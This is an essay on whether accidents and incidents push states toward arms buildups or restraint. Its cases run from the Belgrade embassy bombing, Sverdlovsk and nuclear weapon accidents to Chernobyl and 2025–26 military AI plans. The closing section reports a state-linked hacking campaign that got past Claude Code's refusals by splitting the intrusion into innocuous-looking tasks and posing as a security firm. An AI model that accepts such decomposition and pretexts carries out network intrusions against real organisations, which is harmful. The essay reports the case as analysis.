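On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, as the Australian defence magazine ADBR recounts. Three people died, according to the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call* (2024).

American officials said that the bombs had hit their intended target, but that the CIA had supplied the wrong location. The agency had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-trading directorate a few hundred metres away. Its officers had the street address but no map showing the building, so they estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets. Their maps did not show the Chinese embassy, which had moved to the site in 1996, and the military's databases of buildings to avoid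 still listed its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but nobody stopped the mission. The United States later paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

Beijing rejected this explanation. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied Chinese military decisions of the period, told ChinaTalk that Chinese officials did not believe such an advanced military could make such a mistake. They had watched American bombs hit individual buildings in Iraq in 1991. But a guided bomb goes to the coordinates it is given, so its accuracy doesn't show that the coordinates were right. Cunningham added that once China's top leader had decided the bombing was deliberate, his view became the official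 position and was hard to reverse.

Suspicion lasted among specialists too. Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* reports that 16 of 28 Chinese security experts surveyed in 2002 thought the bombing was intentional. Fourteen of those 16 did not suspect President Bill Clinton, so they presumably blamed people below him. In October 1999 two European newspapers, The Observer and Politiken, reported that NATO bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying signals for the Yugoslav army. The American account, that the bombing was an accident, is still much more likely. The United States needed China not to veto a United Nations settlement of the war, and destroying a radio relay would hardly have been worth the risk of a veto.

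### What Beijing sped up

Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to search urgently for ways to pressure the United States in a future crisis. Prospect describes a reported emergency meeting at which the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, decided to speed up work on *shashoujian* weapons. The word, often translated as "assassin's mace", refers to something a weaker fighter can use to disable a stronger one.

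Tai Ming Cheung, who studies Chinese defence technology at the University of California, San Diego, describes the 995 programme, apparently named after the year and month of the bombing, as the bombing's main result. *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) calls the programme Beijing's strategic response to the bombing and credits it with starting work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems, anti-satellite weapons and stealthy fighter aircraft. But an earlier paper, *How China’s Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country’s Military Technological Rise* (Cheung, 2018), places the bombing last in a series of alarms, after the American victory in the Gulf War and the tension over Taiwan in the mid-1990s.

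The Taiwan crisis began in 1995, when the United States gave a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. China fired missiles into the waters around the island, and in 1996 the United States sent aircraft carriers. Cunningham argues that this crisis convinced Chinese leaders that they might have to fight the United States over Taiwan. Her research, which she summarised in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, lets us separate what began with this crisis from what began after the Belgrade embassy bombing.

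| Weapon | Before the bombing | After the bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional missiles | Leaders chose a larger, more accurate force in December 1995 | Leaders decided that this force would not be enough |
| Offensive cyber operations | The PLA studied them after the Gulf War but did not pursue them | Leaders decided to pursue them |
| Anti-satellite weapons | The PLA began considering them after the Taiwan crisis | Jiang probably approved them between late 2000 and late 2002, and China tested one in 2007 |

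The cyber programme is the one most likely to have resulted from the bombing. The PLA had known about what it called "computer virus weapons" for years, so a new technology doesn't explain the timing. But the bombing wasn't the only influence. PLA study groups examined the whole Kosovo war, including attacks in which Serbian hackers defaced NATO web pages, and saw that a weak country could trouble a strong one with few resources. They would probably have drawn some of the same lessons if the bombs had hit the intended building.

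The link is weaker for the anti-satellite weapons. Jiang probably made the decision on them about one and a half to three and a half years after the bombing, and another crisis began in April 2001, when an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a “New Era”* traces the decision to build the anti-ship missiles to the American carriers of 1996, whereas Cheung lists the missiles under the 995 programme. Both may be right if the 1996 crisis created the demand for the missiles and the bombing led to the funding.

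After the bombing, some Chinese officials considered moving defence up the list of national priorities, according to a text posted by the USC US-China Institute, but at their summer retreat in August 1999 the leaders confirmed that economic growth and science still mattered more. The armed forces therefore had to choose carefully what to buy. In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham explains that leaders wanted something quick and believable. Matching American conventional forces would have taken decades, and senior scientists doubted that a threat to use nuclear weapons first would work against a country that could reply in kind.

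She calls what Jiang saw in 1999 a "leverage deficit", meaning that China had too little with which to threaten a stronger opponent. China could do little in response to the bombing, and it would have been just as weak if everyone in Beijing had believed the story about the maps. Disbelief made the weakness urgent, because a deliberate attack might be repeated. If the bombing was an accident, the two governments could reduce the risk of another by exchanging embassy addresses and talking more quickly in a crisis.

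### The leak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980 the Carter administration publicly asked whether the cause was an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. If the laboratory was making anthrax as a weapon, the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such work. The administration raised the question during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva.

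The two explanations implied different patterns of illness. Bad meat would mainly cause gut infections, scattered wherever people had bought it, while airborne spores would cause chest infections downwind of the source. But no foreign investigator could visit the city to check. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government on biological weapons, heard Soviet doctors present the meat story in 1988 and found it plausible.

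Meselson changed his mind once he could collect evidence himself. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson's team made the first of two visits to the city. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Meselson and his colleagues showed that during the day on 2 April 1979 most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed a wind from the north that day.

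American officials were right about the accident and right to suspect a banned programme, but they were less reliable on the size of the leak. Some intelligence reports in the 1980s suggested that kilograms of spores had escaped, while Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and almost a gram. A release that small could have come from a laboratory working on vaccines, which the treaty permits, so the leak alone could not prove that the Soviet Union was making weapons. Most of the proof came from scientists who defected from 1989 onwards and described a secret programme employing tens of thousands of people.

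Ken Alibek had been deputy head of Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme behind a civilian front. In his memoir *Biohazard* he recalled that he and his colleagues never believed President Richard Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. They assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. This was the form of the security dilemma that Jervis thought most dangerous, because defensive research looks so much like offensive research. Testing an anthrax vaccine, for example, requires growing anthrax. The Soviet officials were mistaken about the United States, but their belief helped them justify a programme that American officials had good reason to fear.

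### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of a poison attack in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them from the Hmong minority, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people bleed, vomit and die. Chemists had found trichothecenes, poisons made by certain moulds, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. In March 1982 Haig told Congress that chemical and toxin attacks by the Soviet Union and its allies had killed more than 10,000 people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

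The yellow spots were full of pollen. Government scientists suggested that the attackers had mixed it in deliberately. In 1983, Meselson and the botanist Joan Nowicke proposed that the spots were bee droppings. Bees digest the contents of pollen grains and excrete the empty shells, and the grains in the samples were empty. The next year Meselson went to Thailand with the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, where they saw giant honeybees leave their nests in large numbers and defecate together in flight, and some of the droppings fell on them. Chinese researchers had already given the same explanation in 1977 for a yellow rain in Jiangsu province.

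The sickness cannot be explained by the bees, as the spots can, so there the case against Haig's claim rests on failed attempts to confirm it. Army chemists could not find the poisons in the many samples they tested, and an American team that began re-interviewing refugees in 1983 found that much of the earlier testimony was second-hand or inconsistent. Some researchers still disagree, including Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer, who reviewed the declassified records in 2007 and considered the evidence for some kind of attack stronger than Meselson did. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. Laotian and Vietnamese forces certainly attacked the Hmong, possibly with tear gas or other chemicals. But a Soviet campaign with mould toxins is unlikely, and the yellow rain was almost certainly not a weapon.

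### The case for nerve gas

In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet violations of arms treaties that cited both Sverdlovsk and the toxin attacks. It was reasonable to connect them, since a government that breaks a treaty in one place is more likely to break it in another. But one violation doesn't prove another, and the supposed toxin was bee droppings. It would be just as wrong to conclude from that error that the Soviets were telling the truth when they blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on tainted meat.

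The administration used the violations to argue for binary chemical weapons. These keep two less toxic chemicals apart inside a shell or bomb until it is in flight, when they mix to form a nerve agent. The United States had not made new chemical weapons since 1969, and officials said it needed a modern stockpile to deter Soviet use. They also said binary weapons would be safer to store and move than the old ones.

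The Army had asked for a binary factory in the 1970s, well before either accusation, and Congress had refused. In 1980, within months of the public accusation about Sverdlovsk, Congress voted about $3 million to start building one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. The Soviet Union had also invaded Afghanistan by then, so the vote alone doesn't show how much the anthrax leak influenced Congress.

The later votes suggest that yellow rain persuaded few doubters. The House refused money for production in 1982, when Haig's charge was new and had hardly been challenged. In 1983 the Senate tied twice, and Vice-President George H. W. Bush broke both ties in favour of the weapons, but Congress left the money out of the final budget. Congress approved the money only in 1985, after Meselson and his colleagues had published their evidence about the bees. By then a presidential commission had backed the programme,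 Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and supporters had accepted conditions, including consultation with NATO allies. The factory began assembling shells in December 1987, and the government ended production in 1990.

Spending on protection rose sooner. The Pentagon's budget for chemical weapons and for defence against chemical and biological attack grew from a little over $100 million a year in the late 1970s to roughly $1 billion by the mid-1980s, and the much smaller budget for biological defence research grew several-fold. Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Israel had captured Soviet-made vehicles with built-in protection against gas in 1973, and the US Army had already begun to rebuild its neglected Chemical Corps.

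Masks, detectors and vaccines were a sensible response to Sverdlovsk, whether or not the yellow rain allegations were true, because soldiers might need them against any attacker. Building up nerve gas made less sense as a response. A larger American stockpile would not have prevented a leak inside a Soviet laboratory, and it could have deterred a toxin attack only if someone had been planning one. The best argument for a larger stockpile was that the Soviet Union had a large stock of chemical weapons, and that argument did not depend on either incident.

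### The action-reaction dispute

In 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described the nuclear arms race as an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side builds weapons in response to the other's. If he was right, a state that builds after an accident should expect its rival to build too. Some defence analysts, mostly conservative, have long replied that governments follow their own plans.

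In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Payne (2021) calls the usual version of McNamara's idea "generally bogus". Payne, a former Pentagon official, and his colleague David Trachtenberg rely mainly on what happened after the United States held back. The largest growth in Soviet offensive power came after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which its supporters had predicted would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more missiles. General Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet arms-control official, said the treaty had freed resources for missiles with several warheads. Harold Brown, President Carter's Defense Secretary, summed up the pattern as "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Andrew Marshall's 1972 study for the RAND Corporation had similarly found no well-documented, rapid cycle of action and reaction.

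This is good evidence that American restraint does not reliably produce restraint elsewhere, but weaker evidence that rivals ignore each other. Payne himself says that American programmes since the 1960s were reactions to Soviet arms and aggression, which is an action-reaction theory with the Soviet Union acting first. Trachtenberg also accepts that the two sides' programmes interacted. The former officials interviewed for their study were all American. Those who think rivals do respond to each other can point to the Soviet missile buildup after the Cuban missile crisis.

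China's record supports both sides. The missile force asked for conventional missiles in the late 1980s largely to secure its own future, because it had only nuclear weapons and expected wars to be fought without them. The missiles were available because the United States had pressed China not to export them to the Middle East. Cunningham also attributes China's faster nuclear buildup since 2019 mainly to changes in who influences nuclear strategy within China, although she told ChinaTalk that its planners want a force more likely to survive an American attack. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who joined the conversation, suspects that other crises would have pushed China to modernise if these had not.

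Horowitz is probably right about modernisation in general, which was under way before 1999. Cunningham replies that if the crises hadn't happened, China might have built better conventional forces without investing in cyber and anti-satellite weapons to threaten escalation. The order of events supports her argument about cyber weapons, because the PLA had the idea for years and acted on it only after Jiang's instruction.

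A search for rapid reactions would miss much of this. China tested its anti-satellite missile nearly eight years after the bombing. Partly because of China's weapons, the United States has since set up a Space Force and begun planning for many small satellites instead of a few large ones. Chinese strategists now worry about those satellites in turn.

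## Incidents that brought restraint, or nothing

Historians study the sinking of the Maine and the Belgrade embassy bombing partly because a war or a weapons programme followed. Accidents that changed nothing attract far less attention, so a collection of famous cases makes buildups look more common than they are. Correcting this selection bias requires a list of incidents compiled without regard to what followed, and the Pentagon's list of accidents with American nuclear weapons comes close to that.

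### Thirty-two accidents

After a Titan II missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, government researchers compiled a list of 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. The explosion prompted the list, according to Unredacted (2013), a blog about declassified documents. The researchers counted unexpected events in which a nuclear weapon or one of its radioactive parts burned, exploded, leaked or went missing, along with any that endangered the public. Most were aircraft crashes and fires, and none caused a nuclear explosion.

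The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group led by retired officers, reprinted the Pentagon's summaries with its own notes in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981). That report and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) together mention a change in equipment, procedure or policy after six of the 32 accidents.

| Accident | What changed |
|---|---|
| January 1958: a B-47 bomber burns at an overseas base | The Air Force paused its alert exercises and checked the wheels of its B-47s |
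| March 1958: a B-47 drops a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina | Crews had to lock their bombs in place |
| January 1961: a B-52 breaks up over Goldsboro, North Carolina | Engineers strengthened the B-52 and added safety devices to weapons |
| January 1966: a B-52 crashes at Palomares, Spain | Contributed to the end of armed airborne alert |
| January 1968: a B-52 crashes near Thule, Greenland | Contributed to the end of armed airborne alert |
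| September 1980: the Titan II explodes at Damascus | The Air Force decided to fill in the silo |

On this count, about a fifth of the accidents led to some change, two helped to end a programme, and none enlarged one. Such accidents could still sometimes lead to buildups. If 9 per cent of them did, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no examples among 32. Short accident summaries are also unlikely to mention later budget requests. Weapons designers did cite the plutonium scattered at Palomares and Thule when they argued for redesigned warheads, and a history released by the National Security Archive (2022) describes years of work on the risk that an accident might detonate a weapon.

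The base rate also depends on what counts as an accident. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, report that the official total rose from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, and that even the 1980 list omitted four accidents with Thor rockets at Johnston Island in 1962. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a study in the 1970s found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. That figure counts weapons rather than events, but it suggests that the official list leaves out many smaller mishaps, most of which presumably changed little.

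Secrecy explains some of the inaction. The Pentagon normally refused to confirm or deny that a nuclear weapon was at any particular place, and it published no list of accidents until 1968. But newspapers covered Mars Bluff widely, so secrecy does not explain the response there. The bomb's conventional explosive wrecked Walter Gregg's house and slightly injured him and five members of his family. The Air Force paid them $54,000 and told crews to lock their bombs in, which made accidental drops less likely but crashes more dangerous. Nobody could blame the Soviet Union for the accident, just as nobody could blame it for NORAD's faulty chip.

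The list of 32 accidents is better evidence that buildups cause accidents than of the reverse. Twelve happened from 1957 to 1959, when tension with the Soviet Union had increased the pace of bomber operations. Only one happened after 1968, by which time the Air Force had stopped flying armed bombers on alert and relied more on missiles. Missiles had accidents too, but most did not meet the threshold for the list. It includes none of the 125 accidents that the Air Force disclosed at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979.

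### Missiles, bombers and the end of airborne alert

The Strategic Air Command began regular airborne alert flights in 1958. Bombers already in the air with nuclear weapons could retaliate even if a Soviet attack destroyed their bases. In the early 1960s, under the code name Chrome Dome, about a dozen B-52s flew these missions each day.

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling aircraft above Palomares, Spain. Three of the bombs landed near the village, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields. The US Navy took about eighty days to recover the fourth from the sea. Spain banned nuclear-armed flights over its territory before the end of January. On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in another B-52 near the American base at Thule, Greenland, after the crew had stowed seat cushions too close to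 a heat source. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice, and its four bombs broke up and contaminated the ice. According to *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004), Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off its alert aircraft the next day.

The Pentagon gave two reasons besides the accidents for ending the programme, although the timing suggests that Thule ended it. The flights were expensive, and the Pentagon now had intercontinental missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. A U.S. Air Force history of the alert force concludes that the two accidents "alone were insufficient" to end the flights. The Air Force has a motive to play down the accidents, because crediting them would imply that the flights had been too dangerous all along.

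But the dates mostly support the Air Force. By April 1964 it had as many intercontinental missiles on alert as bombers on ground alert. In December 1965, a month before Palomares, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced plans to retire all 80 B-58 bombers and some 350 older B-52s, while the number of long-range missiles on land and at sea grew from 1,238 to 1,710, as Time reported. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he also proposed keeping 43 per cent of the bombers on alert instead of the 53 per cent the Joint Chiefs wanted, which would help save about $1 billion over five years.

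McNamara tried to end airborne alert in 1966, but the Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the reduction to before the Palomares accident. Other accounts put it later that year, in which case the accident may have contributed. Either way, armed bombers kept flying until a second crash, at Thule, even though missiles had made the flights dispensable and McNamara considered them unnecessary.

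Two earlier accidents support this reading. In January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke apart over Goldsboro, and one of its two bombs came down with five of its six safety devices no longer working, according to the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg. Another B-52 crashed in California that March with two nuclear weapons aboard. The United States had few intercontinental missiles then, and the Pentagon expanded the alert flights later that year. The comparison is imperfect, because these crashes happened in the United States and did not spread plutonium across another country.

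The Danish government mattered a good deal at Thule. Denmark, which governs Greenland, prohibited nuclear weapons there, and the crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag declared that aircraft carrying such weapons could not fly over the island, but Kristensen found that at least two had flown over it every day for almost a decade. According to the State Department, four months of negotiations ended in a new agreement. Later alert flights avoided Greenland even though they no longer carried nuclear weapons.

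Still, the United States gave up only one way of keeping its nuclear forces ready. In 1968 it kept about 40 per cent of its bombers on ground alert, along with nearly all its missiles, of which it had far more than in 1961. Similarly, after the Damascus explosion, Reagan's October 1981 plan retired the ageing Titan IIs but also called for new bombers and missiles.

### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

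Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, came much closer to producing an international limit on weapons. Its designers expected about six megatons and got fifteen, because a form of lithium they had expected to stay inert took part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the Americans evacuated more than 200 people. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator died in September. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said the boat must have been well inside the danger area, but it had been outside.

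India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April 1954, and more than 30 million Japanese people eventually signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. But the United States only enlarged the danger area, and it exploded five more devices by mid-May. In July the British cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. At the end of that year, the Bravo test would have looked like an incident that changed nothing, or perhaps one that brought a buildup.

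The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their nuclear tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the Americans followed. Negotiators could not agree on how many inspections it would take to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water while leaving underground tests legal.

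The Partial Test Ban Treaty addressed fallout well because it allowed only underground tests, and a bomb exploded deep underground normally scatters little fallout. But it did not stop weapons development, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories and preparations to resume atmospheric tests if necessary. The Bravo test made fallout a political issue, but the treaty came nine years later, after other events that included the Cuban missile crisis.

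That crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The deployment was deliberate, so it was not a safety incident, but the confrontation included several near-misses. On 27 October an American U-2 pilot lost his bearings on a flight from Alaska and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to escort him home. According to American Heritage, the number of American bombers in the air rose from 12 to 66.

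The two governments had also found communication dangerously slow. A letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. On 20 June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between the capitals, and in August they signed the test ban. The hotline did not require either side to give up any weapons, nor does the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026.

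The Soviet Union meanwhile began the missile buildup that took it past 1,500 launchers by 1972. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had 156 intercontinental missiles and another 144 on submarines, while the Soviet Union had about 36 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, warned the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again.

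The humiliation in Cuba probably sped up a Soviet missile buildup that would have happened in some form anyway. Moscow approved the heavy R-36 missile in April 1962, six months before the crisis. It approved the smaller UR-100, which it later deployed in far greater numbers, in March 1963, so the UR-100 is more likely to have grown out of the crisis. But the Soviet Union also had to match the growing Minuteman force, and the leaders who removed Khrushchev in 1964 were more willing than he was to pay for a large arsenal.

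The two outcomes are compatible because they addressed different problems. A hotline made war by misunderstanding less likely, which both governments wanted, but it did nothing about the weakness that had forced Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles. A single crisis can persuade a government both to cooperate against a shared danger and to arm itself for the next confrontation. After the Belgrade bombing, Jiang Zemin was in a position similar to Khrushchev's.

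### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people fled the area. American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. No new American plant began construction for decades. But AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey by a group that studies the future of AI, points out that before the accident, safety rules were becoming stricter and utilities had cancelled many planned plants. The accident therefore explains only part of the change.

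Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but governments did not negotiate a treaty. The faults lay in American plants and regulation, which the United States could correct alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation, expanded its voluntary work instead. It began offering safety reviews of individual plants in 1982, and in 1984 and 1985 it published guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting radioactive releases that might cross a border.

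Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. By the end of September, the IAEA's members had adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how states can request and provide help. The negotiators could start from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, so it could take part without attending a conference run by its Western rivals.

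Neither convention limits the number of reactors or sets a safety standard, and states need not report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may. States agreed quickly, partly because the conventions required so little of them. Most of the restraint came from individual countries. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum, and the Soviet Union slowed its construction of new ones.

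Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, also used the Chernobyl disaster to argue for restraint in weapons. In a televised speech about it on 14 May 1986, he extended the Soviet Union's unilateral halt to nuclear tests until August and urged the United States to join. The appeal failed, as arguments for a buildup also can, because of how the rival responded. The Reagan administration refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

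### Five proposed conditions

Writers on AI governance have used cases like these to ask when an incident leads to an international agreement. One list gives five conditions: a competent institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a workable solution is ready. The table applies them to six cases, including the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

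| Case | Existing institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Weak | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partial test ban after nine years |
| Cuban missile crisis | Weak | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Hotline and test ban within ten months |
| Thule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | US–Danish agreement after four months of talks |
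| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only at home | None |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | Unclear | Partly | Voluntary action plan |

Chernobyl fits the list perfectly, but it is one of the cases that inspired it. The 1986 accident caused harm across borders, unlike Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. But the Cuban missile crisis led to two agreements without any such harm, so a shared danger may matter more than damage already done. The IAEA existed during all three nuclear accidents, so an institution alone isn't enough. Nor is one always necessary, since Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline between themselves.

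The six cases do not show whether a clear cause matters, because the cause was clear in all of them. COVID-19 offers some evidence that countries can reach an agreement even when the cause is disputed. Governments still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation and without the United States. The dispute may have made agreement harder.

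Aligned interests are the hardest condition to judge fairly, because once governments have signed a treaty, it is easy to conclude that their interests must have aligned. The condition is useful only if someone can assess it before the outcome is known, and in 1954 few observers would have predicted that the United States and the Soviet Union would ban atmospheric tests within a decade.

Six cases are also too few to separate five conditions. If outcomes were recorded only as agreement or no agreement, and a coin toss decided whether each condition was present in each case, there would still be about a 44 per cent chance that at least one condition matched the outcomes with no more than one exception. The real entries leave more room for error than coin tosses because words like "partly" and "mostly" can be read in whichever way suits the theory. The cases also aren't independent. Castle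 Bravo and the missile crisis are linked to the same treaty, and the negotiators after Chernobyl benefited from work done after Three Mile Island.

Studies of restraint have their own selection bias. AI Impacts looks for events whose resulting policies shaped an industry for decades, yet it records treaties after only two of its twelve entries, Chernobyl and the discovery of the ozone hole. Some of the restraint it lists also had little connection to the incident. Public opposition to genetically modified crops rose in Europe after mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed and had nothing to do with genetic modification. Campaigners can misuse incidents to argue for restraint as well as for military buildup.

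*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) draws on financial, cyber and health crises as well as Chernobyl. It argues that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and expertise, and that crises often produce new rules but don't reliably produce good ones. The accidents on the Pentagon's list did not often produce new rules, though the paper is about much larger shocks.

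Their claim about institutions is still the most convincing explanation, because it doesn't depend only on counting cases. One can trace how the IAEA's 1985 guidelines, which governments were free to ignore, led to the conventions they adopted the next year. Drafting those conventions from nothing during the Cold War, while the Soviet government was still trying to conceal the scale of the disaster, would almost certainly have taken longer than five months.

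## AI misuse and military AI errors

The Pentagon had ambitious plans for AI before any of the incidents below became public, so a budget increase soon after one of them may have been unrelated to it.

### What the Pentagon had already planned

In June 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, the first time it had given the field its own budget line. Most of the money, about $9.4 billion, was for uncrewed aircraft. A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 measures to speed up American AI, build data centres and promote American technology abroad.

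Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the military's AI strategy on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He started seven projects. One would look for new ways to fight with AI, another would develop agents to help plan campaigns and strike targets, and a third, GenAI.mil, would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board meeting monthly could waive any requirement not set by law, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

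Hegseth's reason was that military AI is a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend. He didn't explain how he had weighed these risks, and he cited no accident, attack or foreign breakthrough. He asked for monthly reports on how quickly the projects put AI into service, and for measures of how much people used it and how it affected their missions, but not for a count of its errors.

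The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 included $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres, supercomputers and advanced chips. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reports that officials justified the plan by saying that the government would own the infrastructure and could use its buying power, and that the plan followed the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The request is more than twice the 2026 figure, but the difference does not measure growth because the earlier money mostly bought drones rather than computers. Congress would also have to approve the money. Some event may have privately led officials to raise the figure, but the reasons they gave in public predated the incidents.

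### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. On 13 November it announced that hackers had used the agent to break into computer networks. It called the group GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

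People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the rest, including looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data. Claude would normally refuse such requests, so the hackers split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and pretended to work for a security company testing its client's defences. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

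The campaign was a misuse of a company's product and, because a state was apparently behind it, also a hostile act. If Anthropic identified the group correctly, blaming a rival was more reasonable than it had been after the Maine exploded. But outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. Several security researchers complained that the company had published none of the technical traces that would help others find the same intruders. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim about Claude's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

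Anthropic held the best evidence and had a commercial interest in how people interpreted it, much as the Army's anthrax laboratory did after the 2001 letters. The misuse was embarrassing, but it also advertised how capable Claude was. Few critics doubted that hackers had used the AI; they mostly questioned how much of the work it had done.

Anthropic defended its continued release of models that people could misuse in this way by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. It pointed out that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the campaign. It urged security teams to try AI for detecting intrusions and finding weaknesses, and developers to improve their safeguards and share information about threats. Anthropic was thus using a case of AI misuse to argue for wider use of AI in defence. This would address part of the problem, since better monitoring might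 have helped a victim notice the hackers sooner. But the attack ran through Anthropic's own service, so the company could have stopped all of it by recognising the hackers' accounts earlier.

Others drew different conclusions. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for AI regulation to become an immediate national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating Murphy. The House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify in December. Hegseth signed his strategy eight weeks after the announcement. It did not mention the campaign, although a Chinese operation against American targets would have supported an argument about a race with China.

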